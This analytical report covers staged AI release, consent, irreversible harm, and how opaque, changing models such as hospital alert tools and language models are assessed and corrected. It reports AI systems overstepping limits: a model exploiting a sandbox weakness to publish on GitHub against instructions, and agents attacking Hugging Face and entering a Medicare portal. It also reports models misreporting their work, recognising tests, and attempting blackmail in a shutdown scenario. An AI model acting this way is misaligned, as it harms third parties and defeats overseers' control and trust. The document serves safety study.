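Far fewer people had access to a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and described in July 2026. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub.

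OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. After pausing access, the company added a monitor that tracks the whole series and can pause the work and alert the user. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. This is reasonable evidence of improvement on known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its behaviour when a situation was replayed.

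OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was adjusting them to interrupt staff less often. Fewer interruptions make careless approval less likely, but each adjustment could let a real problem through. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence for staged release, because existing tests had missed the failures and few people were using the model when they appeared.

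### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These press accounts rely largely on statements by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and give no failure rates.

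Jain said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that a persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask. The long-horizon model had shown the same problem.

OpenAI already had a test for this kind of behaviour, built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It measures whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. GPT-6.1 Astra later overstepped its limits in OpenAI's own tests. A test based on one incident can show that a developer has dealt with that failure, even if similar failures remain.

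OpenAI planned to train new models from GPT-6.1 Astra's base and investigate the causes of that model's problems, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model may still report much more accurately than GPT-6.1, which had fallen short in this area among others. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain on an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users. Outsiders cannot tell whether that bar moved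 between September and November because they don't know where it is.

| | GPT-4o update | Long-horizon model | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | The public | A limited group inside OpenAI | OpenAI's internal testers |
| How the fault came to light | Two days of public use | Monitored internal use | Tests before release |
| What OpenAI did | Restored the previous version | Paused access, then restored it with new safeguards | Cancelled the release |
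| Effect outside the company | Users received sycophantic answers for up to five days | Other people used the published results | None reported |

The later cases exposed fewer people, but this does not prove that OpenAI's process steadily improved, because the faults were different and OpenAI decided what to disclose about each.

### Users who have not consented

ChatGPT's users could not have agreed to take part in the April experiment. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it considered the changes fairly subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about them.

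Facebook had faced the same objection after altering the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to see whether other people's emotions affected what the users wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* and treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern.

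Defenders of such tests point out that releasing a change to everyone at once also exposes people to unknown effects, and the company learns less from it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often disapprove of testing two policies against each other even when they would accept either one for everybody. The defenders' argument is good when nobody has grounds to think either option is harmful, but it doesn't excuse a company that has such grounds and tells nobody.

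After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In some cases it would also add an "alpha" phase for users who choose to try a model early. Relying on volunteers largely solves the problem of consent, but they are probably more confident with the technology than most people. They could easily miss the harm that a model's constant agreement does to someone who is lonely or ill.

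People who are affected by a system but never use it cannot opt in or out. The EU AI Act covers some of these cases. Article 60 generally requires companies that test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them to get participants' informed consent and to be able to reverse or disregard the systems' decisions. It would not normally apply to a routine update to a general chatbot.

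Some patients on the ward testing the alert tool may be unconscious. The hospital could tell patients and relatives about the trial, ask an ethics committee that includes former patients to approve it, and keep hourly rounds for everyone. This would respect patients more than just adding a line about software to the admission form.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version of ChatGPT does not help someone who has already left a job on its advice. The long-horizon model's results also stayed in circulation after OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission from GitHub, because other people had seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Little harm came of this, since what those people gained was a useful technique. If the model had published medical records, people could have copied them just as quickly.

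A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, cannot reverse the release, because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying the company's open model, writing in a post that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A developer can still let a small group test the model first, but publishing the weights has to be the last stage.

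Supporters of staged release reply that holding a system back until it seems perfect only postpones its failures, which may then affect everyone at once. Like Kwik, who accepts that nobody can prevent every first accident, they would rather learn from failures while these are still small. Their argument is convincing for harms that start small and are easy to see, but not if the first serious failure is a catastrophe or if a model does damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

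Learning from use suits problems like false warnings on a hospital ward much better than the escape of a model that can break into other companies' computers. OpenAI warns that failures missed by tests may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks. When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the developer therefore needs strong evidence of safety before the first stage of release, from tests of what the model can do and how well its containment works.

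### What approval ratings measure

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at that moment. The programmer Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Suppose a man who is furious with his sister asks whether he should stop speaking to her. The model agrees with him, and he gives it a thumbs-up. He may regret his decision a month later, but nobody follows up with him or asks his sister what she thinks.

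Nurses' ratings could mislead the alert tool's designers in the same way. Suppose one version sends six false warnings a shift and misses 10% of deteriorating patients, while another sends two and misses 20%. Nurses may well prefer the second, because they notice every false warning but may never learn that the tool missed a patient who deteriorated on the next shift. If the company trained the tool on their ratings, it would reward the tool for missing patients and create a self-reinforcing data loop.

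Ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped the company recognise the GPT-4o problem within two days. The danger comes from training a model to win approval, because a rise in its ratings may then show only that it has become better at pleasing people.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement, even when user tests look good. This addresses the mistake it made in April 2025, but the testers work for the company that wants to release the model. The company behind the alert tool could collect nurses' ratings and pay doctors from another hospital to review a random sample of patients the tool sent no warning about.

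## Whether opaque and changing models can be assessed

Doctors can find patients the alert tool missed by reviewing a sample. They may not be able to find out why if the model is opaque, and their count of missed patients may be out of date as soon as the company releases another version. Either problem can occur without the other. A paper chart that gives points for a fast pulse and low blood pressure is transparent, but it can become less accurate when the ward's patients change. A neural network that nobody retrains remains opaque, but testers know it is the same network they tested last year.

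### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some models secret, as the alert tool's maker might do to protect its product from competitors. People may also lack the skill to read a model, so a medical director who received the tool's complete code might learn nothing from it. The third source is scale, because a learned model combines so many inputs in so many calculations that even its makers cannot make sense of them.

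A contract or a regulator can make a company open its files, and a hospital can hire an expert to read them. Neither step solves the problem of scale, because reading a network's weights is very different from reviewing ordinary code. In ordinary code, a programmer might write a rule that sends a warning when potassium rises above 6. A reviewer can find that line, ask a doctor whether 6 is the right limit, and check which other lines depend on it.

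Suppose instead that the alert tool is a small neural network that passes 40 readings through two layers of 100 calculating units each. It contains 14,301 numbers, while the models behind chatbots contain billions. A reviewer could read all 14,301 in an afternoon and still not know how the tool treats dialysis patients, because that depends on how thousands of them combine. Kapusta and colleagues add that a small change in the input can cause a chaotic change in the output, and that engineers typically have no formal theory to guarantee how such a model will behave.

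### Three kinds of change

Let X stand for a patient's readings and Y for whether the patient deteriorates within a day. How often each combination occurs depends on two things:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which readings occur on the ward, and P(Y | X) is the chance of deterioration given those readings. An *input shift* changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). This happens if the ward takes more patients in their eighties, but an eighty-year-old with the same readings is in as much danger as before. A *shift in the input-output relation* changes P(Y | X). For example, when the new laboratory machine reports higher lactate for the same blood, a reading of 4 comes from a healthier patient than it used to.

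The hospital can detect a shift in inputs immediately by comparing this week's readings with last year's. To detect a shift in the relation between readings and outcomes, it has to wait for the outcomes, and treatment alters those, as when a patient's blood pressure held because staff gave fluids after a warning.

The model can change too:

| Situation | What changes | What an old test still shows | What testers need now |
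|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model in a changing setting | The patients, the equipment or the treatment | How the model responds to given readings | Evidence that those responses suit the present patients |
| Periodic retraining | The model, on known dates | How an earlier version performed | A test of each version before release |
| Learning during use | The model, possibly after every patient | How the model performed on the day of the test | Continuous checks, limits on how far the model may move, and saved copies to return to |

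Kapusta and colleagues describe learning during use as, in effect, drift inside the system. They call for careful configuration control, including knowing exactly which version is running. This is straightforward for the alert tool because the company retrains it by hand. A tool that learned from every patient would have no fixed version to which a test result could apply, so a cautious hospital might insist that it learn only between scheduled tests.

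### Fewer ill patients, fewer correct warnings

A frozen model can become much less useful even though its response to every reading stays the same. Suppose the alert tool has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it sends a warning for 80% of deteriorating patients. Its *specificity* is 90%, meaning that it sends no warning for 90% of stable patients. The hospital then opens a unit for its sickest patients, and the share of patients who deteriorate on the original ward falls from 10% to 2%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

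| | 10% deteriorate | 2% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 80 | 16 |
| Stable patients | 900 | 980 |
| False warnings | 90 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who deteriorate:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

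A nurse who used to find that nearly half of the warnings were for deteriorating patients now finds that only one in seven are. The hospital could easily overlook this change. The total number of warnings has fallen by a third, which a manager might take for an improvement, and retesting the model on the old records would give the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

The company could raise the threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 95%, 22% of warnings would be correct, but the tool would miss two more deteriorating patients per 1,000 patients. The tool may also perform worse on real wards than the table suggests. The table is based on the assumption that the remaining deteriorating patients resemble the earlier ones. If the sickest have left, the others may have less extreme readings that are harder to detect.

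The same loss would occur with the paper chart, so opacity does not cause it. A hospital that replaced an opaque model with a transparent one would still have to keep counting how many of the new model's warnings were correct.

### What a run without failures proves

Testers often want to know how much a perfect result proves. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

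95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the alert tool recognises all 300 dialysis patients who deteriorated in a test, its true failure rate for such patients could plausibly be as high as 1%. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000, the testers would need 3,000 such patients without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of patients tested.

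The trials must also be representative and independent. Results from three hundred patients in city hospitals are poor evidence about a rural ward, and hourly scores from the same patient are not independent.

The bound applies only to the version that produced the results. A ward with 20 deteriorating patients a month would need twelve and a half years to observe 3,000 of them, but the company retrains the model every year, so one ward could not collect enough evidence about any version before the next replaced it. A predetermined change control plan can specify which tests a new version must pass, and a safety case can record which version each result describes, but somebody still has to produce new results for each version.

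Using stored records, the company can run the old and new versions of the model on the same 10,000 past patients in minutes. If the two versions' decisions differ for only 60 patients, doctors can review those 60 and keep the earlier findings for the rest. However, the records cannot include a kind of patient the hospital has only just begun to admit. Engineers who adjust the model after every disappointing run will also gradually fit it to those records, so some of the test patients should be new each time.

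These methods don't require anyone to understand the weights, so a company can assess an opaque model that changes on known dates, at least for failures common enough to appear in a few thousand cases. People disagree about what to do when failures are rarer, or when the test cases may not resemble real use.

### Interpretable models where the stakes are high

Organisations could avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that they should instead use *interpretable* models, whose form designers restrict so that people can understand them. Examples include a short list of rules, or a score that can only rise as a particular reading gets worse.

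Many companies keep an opaque model and add a second one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%. An explanation can even predict the output well while describing the wrong calculation. Journalists at ProPublica built a model to explain COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This is a sound objection to the explanation, although a tool that does not use race as an input can still treat racial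 groups unequally.

Some explanations are accurate but give too little information. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so they show which part of the picture the model used but not how it used it.

Rudin argues that when data is organised into meaningful measurements, interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, although most people assume they are less so. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to understand the results helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. She also cites a model with three rules, based on age and the number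 of past crimes, that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

The alert tool uses the kind of data for which Rudin's argument is strongest. Anyone reading a points chart could have seen that it left out dialysis, and a doctor might have objected before it was used on patients. The company should therefore have to show that its network finds substantially more deteriorating patients than a good chart. If it can't, the hospital has little reason to accept the opacity. But if the network finds 90 of every 100 deteriorating patients and the best chart finds 82, insisting on the chart would mean missing eight more patients in every 100 to make the model easier to check.

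As a compromise, the designers could also restrict the network so that falling blood pressure never lowers a patient's score. Most of the network would remain unreadable, but testers would no longer need to search for that fault. Neither the chart nor the restricted network would show that the designers had counted only transfers to intensive care as deterioration, because that choice is in the training records.

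Rudin accepted that some high-stakes uses might require a completely opaque model, though she had not come across such a case. She wrote before people began asking chatbots for medical advice, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can answer a patient's questions about a discharge letter. Her argument implies that people should not use chatbots for high-stakes decisions, but this is harder to put into practice when millions already do.

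### Relying on behaviour

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before research published in 1971 showed how it relieves pain. They relied on its effects on patients, and testers can likewise assess an opaque model by its outputs. Testers also have an advantage over those doctors, because they can run the same case again with one input changed. If raising only the patient's age from 60 to 61 turns a high score into a low one, they have found a fault without examining the model's weights.

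But software, unlike an aspirin tablet, can behave differently in a trial than in everyday use. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to control pollution fully only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model then behaves better under test than in use, its test results are not representative, and the rule of three gives a bound that is too low.

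*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

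These figures show what models can do when asked, but not whether they notice a test unprompted or behave differently because of it. The study also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and its collection of public conversations may differ from any company's real traffic. The scores depended partly on which model had written the conversation, though Li and colleagues corrected for some of this.

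Some models also write about being tested without being asked to. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found reasoning about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was scheming. Apollo also reported that, after training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

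However, counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and the newer Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

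Researchers also disagree about how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behavior. Work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding or removing a model's written reasoning about tests changed how often it took covert actions. Another study that Donnelly and colleagues cite made similar changes to openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect may depend on the model and on the behavior the test is meant to elicit, so a developer would have to measure it for each new model.

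Behavioural evidence therefore remains strong for the alert tool, which can run silently on ordinary patients and receives the same forty readings in a trial as in normal use. It is weaker for a language model that can distinguish a test from normal use. Developers can make tests more realistic or sample real conversations, but sampling reveals a dangerous failure only after it has reached someone.

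Assessors can also check a model by reading its written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* researchers study a network's *activations*, the numbers that pass through it while it handles a particular input, to try to work out what it is computing. Some people would wait for this research to mature before using opaque models where failures could be catastrophic.

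Researchers at Anthropic introduced one such technique, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a slight change in its activations alters the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. Multiplying an activation by J and translating the result into vocabulary gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

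The team applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the messages, and before it had written anything, words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens, along with "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the activation patterns linked to about thirty words of that second kind and ran the scenario 180 times with and without the change:

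| | Unchanged model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

By the rule of three, 180 runs without blackmail would suggest a true rate below 1.7%, and the rate with the patterns removed was about four times that limit. The comparison is rough because the 180 runs used only six versions of the scenario and were not fully independent. Removing patterns for words such as "experiment" may also have affected more than the model's ability to recognise tests. The result is still good evidence that a perfect score can depend partly on a model recognising the test. Recognising the test was only part of the reason for the model's good behaviour, because the altered model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

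The lens also detected faults that researchers had planted. One model had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks. Researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests that would not have made a reviewer suspicious. As the model began to answer, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. These words were almost absent for a version without that training.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to readers. Routine processing may also bypass the activity the lens detects, so the lens might miss a harmful habit that training had made automatic.

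In most of these examples, the researchers already had some idea of what to look for. A hospital or a regulator would need a method that works on conversations nobody has sorted in advance. Donnelly and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign showed them which prompts the model had treated as tests. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations that came before it, using the Jacobian lens, simple statistical detectors called probes, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations.

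None of the methods was reliable. Guessing would score 50%. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of the lens had a median score of 72%, the best probe 66% and the question-answering model 63%. On one of the four sets, all three did little better or worse than guessing. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose the best of many versions after seeing the results.

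The answer key has its own weaknesses. The sign mostly tracked prompts that looked like exam questions. The model added it to nearly every question in a multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of the requests in a well-known set of safety tests. The methods might do better at detecting the kind of suspicion that the blackmail scenario aroused. However, the model almost stopped adding the sign when it was told in its instructions that the prompt was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues studied one fairly small model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how their findings vary with model size.

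The two papers are therefore compatible. The lens can reveal something important in a particular case and still be too unreliable to sort thousands of cases automatically. Even a much better detector would have the alert tool's problem with prevalence. If it had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the fault occurred in one conversation in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. That could be acceptable if people used it only to choose which records to read, but not if they treated the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

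Changing a model also affects interpretability. The table J describes one model, so developers have to recalculate it after retraining and check that the words still mean what they seem to. The calculation takes little work, but the check takes more because somebody has to find new cases with known right answers.

The harm from waiting for better methods depends on the system. If the hospital waits, patients who would have benefited from a warning don't get one, and the hospital can already learn most of what it needs to know from ordinary tests. Waiting is easier to defend for a model that could break into other companies' computers, though a developer that waits for "full understanding" without defining it may never know when it has waited long enough.

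### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about facts, and better experiments could resolve it. To test tools like the alert tool, a group of hospitals could run a network and the best available points chart silently on the same wards for a year, with both set to produce the same number of false warnings. The hospitals would count the patients each one missed, the faults staff found in each, and how long the company took to correct them. If the network's advantage was small, or disappeared as the wards changed, Rudin would be right about this use. The hospitals should decide beforehand how large an advantage would justify the opacity, since that is a judgement about values.

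A developer could check whether behavioural tests are enough for language models by publishing an upper limit on the rate of each kind of failure before every release. Outside reviewers would then measure the failure rates in a random sample of real use. If the 95% limits were accurate, the real rate should exceed the limit in about one release in 20. If it did so in five of the next 20, the tests would not be representative, perhaps because the models recognised them. Reviewers could discover this without looking inside the models. The method would not work for catastrophes, because reviewers cannot wait for enough of them to estimate a rate.

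Interpretability methods would have to pass a blind trial. One team would plant faults in some models and leave others alone, and a second team would use the methods to identify the faulty models without knowing how many there were. The second team would set its alarm threshold in advance and report both missed faults and false alarms. Its results would be compared with those of people who could only question the models, because a method that finds nothing extra adds work without adding safety. The trial should include models trained to hide their faults and updated versions of models the second team had already examined.

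## Whether findings from use reach designers and change the system

Even an accurate assessment doesn't correct a fault by itself. Between a fault on the ward and a better version of the alert tool, five things have to happen. The false warnings after dialysis show what each one involves:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A nurse sees that most dialysis patients trigger a warning | She sees only her own patients and puts each false warning down to chance |
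| Reported | She tells someone | She fears blame, or there is no form |
| Received | The report reaches an engineer at the company | The hospital files it, or the company's help desk closes it |
| Diagnosed | The engineer finds that the model has no information about dialysis | The report leaves out the times and readings |
| Corrected | The company releases a new version and the hospital installs it | The company has other priorities, or the hospital keeps the old version |

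If four out of five faults get through each of the five steps, the company corrects about 33 in 100 (0.8⁵). If nurses report only one in five of the faults they notice and the other steps stay the same, the figure falls to 8 in 100. Hiring more engineers would then barely help, since even perfect diagnosis would raise the figure only to 10 in 100. This calculation treats all faults alike, although one that kills a patient will probably get through more easily than one that wastes a nurse's time.

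### Faults that nobody on the ward can see

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test of the model, published in a medical journal in June 2021.

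The researchers went back through 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. They found an accuracy of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

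At the alert threshold used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Alerts could have helped most in the 183 sepsis cases, or 7% of the total, that the model identified and in which staff had failed to give timely antibiotics.

Hospitals had been using the model for up to three years by then. Staff might not notice such poor results because they receive alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model across a whole population, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Suppose a doctor sees ten alerts in a month. She would see at most one correct alert about 66% of the time if 12% of alerts were correct, and about 27% of the time if 24% were, so she can learn little from one bad month. She also gets no alert for the patients the model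 misses.

The Michigan result was one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model in which accuracy ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The model could therefore have been good or useless at a given hospital, and the hospital needed its own figures to know which.

### How many hospitals test their AI

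Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deploying the model. This is a reasonable point about a tool that has to work in very different hospitals, but it makes the customer responsible for finding faults in the product.

Many hospitals test their machine learning models for accuracy and bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses a national survey that a hospital's chief information officer typically completes. Among hospitals that used machine learning, the share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that tested most or all of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after launch.

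The trend is encouraging, but the figures probably overstate how common testing is. The survey is voluntary, and information officers who have neglected testing may be less likely to reply. The answers also don't show how good the tests were. A hospital that checked last year's overall accuracy could give the same answer as one that compared missed patients by age, sex and ward.

Roughly three in ten hospitals using machine learning did not test most of their models for accuracy, and the number of models is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict the risks or progress of inpatients in 2025. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their electronic records supplier. A mistake by one supplier can therefore affect hundreds of hospitals,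 but the supplier can also correct it for all of them.

Before deciding whether to use Epic's second sepsis model, Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, tested it thoroughly on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospitals ran the model silently for almost six months on 198,494 visits. Its accuracy was 85%, 89% and 94% under three official definitions of sepsis. A small hospital could hardly repeat this test, because it would need data specialists and years to see enough patients.

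### Reports about medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023.

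Fewer than five AI devices accounted for more than 98% of these reports; the corresponding share for devices without AI was about 85%. Most of the AI reports concerned a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood sugar. Hundreds of AI devices therefore had few or no reports. Some may have worked well or had few users, but nobody can tell from the database because it doesn't record how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues add that the manufacturers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent.

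The reports that did arrive often lacked what an engineer would need:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to find out more. In one case the user of a blood-sugar meter refused to go through the problem with company staff, and in another the user never answered. Two reports were classified as deaths, although each either stated that the device had not caused the death or gave no sign that it had.

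The form itself fits AI badly. A reporter can choose between malfunction, injury and death, and 91% of the reports on AI devices were for malfunctions. A nurse might suspect that a model has become less accurate because the ward's patients are older, or that it misses more women than men. Neither problem is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, so the nurse would have no obvious box to tick.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

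US aviation collects far more reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it around 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt.

The system was set up after an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

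People report to NASA partly because it is in their interest. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and it has no power to punish anyone. It publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from the reports, so that people can see their reports are read.

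A hospital could copy much of this. It could promise not to punish honest mistakes reported within ten days, and send each account to an outside body without the nurse's name. A nurse who fears blame for dismissing a warning would then have a reason to report it, and the outside body could notice if nurses in six hospitals gave the same explanation.

The incentive may be weaker in hospitals, though. A pilot who misses an assigned altitude values the protection because she knows radar may have recorded the mistake, while a nurse may reasonably think nobody will ever look at one dismissed warning. The aviation system also cannot measure how common a problem is, because reports are voluntary. NASA can alert the FAA and manufacturers to a danger but cannot order them to remove it, so the system handles the first three steps well and leaves correction to others.

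### Two OpenAI incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show that findings can take time to reach designers even when a developer runs the system itself and the findings do not have to pass between companies.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Outsiders had no full account until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began, when OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published reports.

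In the other incident, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, one to three months later, and notified the Australian government in September.

Two incidents are too few to show what is typical, and serious incidents that become public may be unusually hard to detect. In both of these, though, detection was the slow step. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident usually start when the company learns of it, so only better monitoring, not a 15-day deadline, could have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI did not know that its agents had entered the Medicare portal.

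### What outsiders can learn about effects after release

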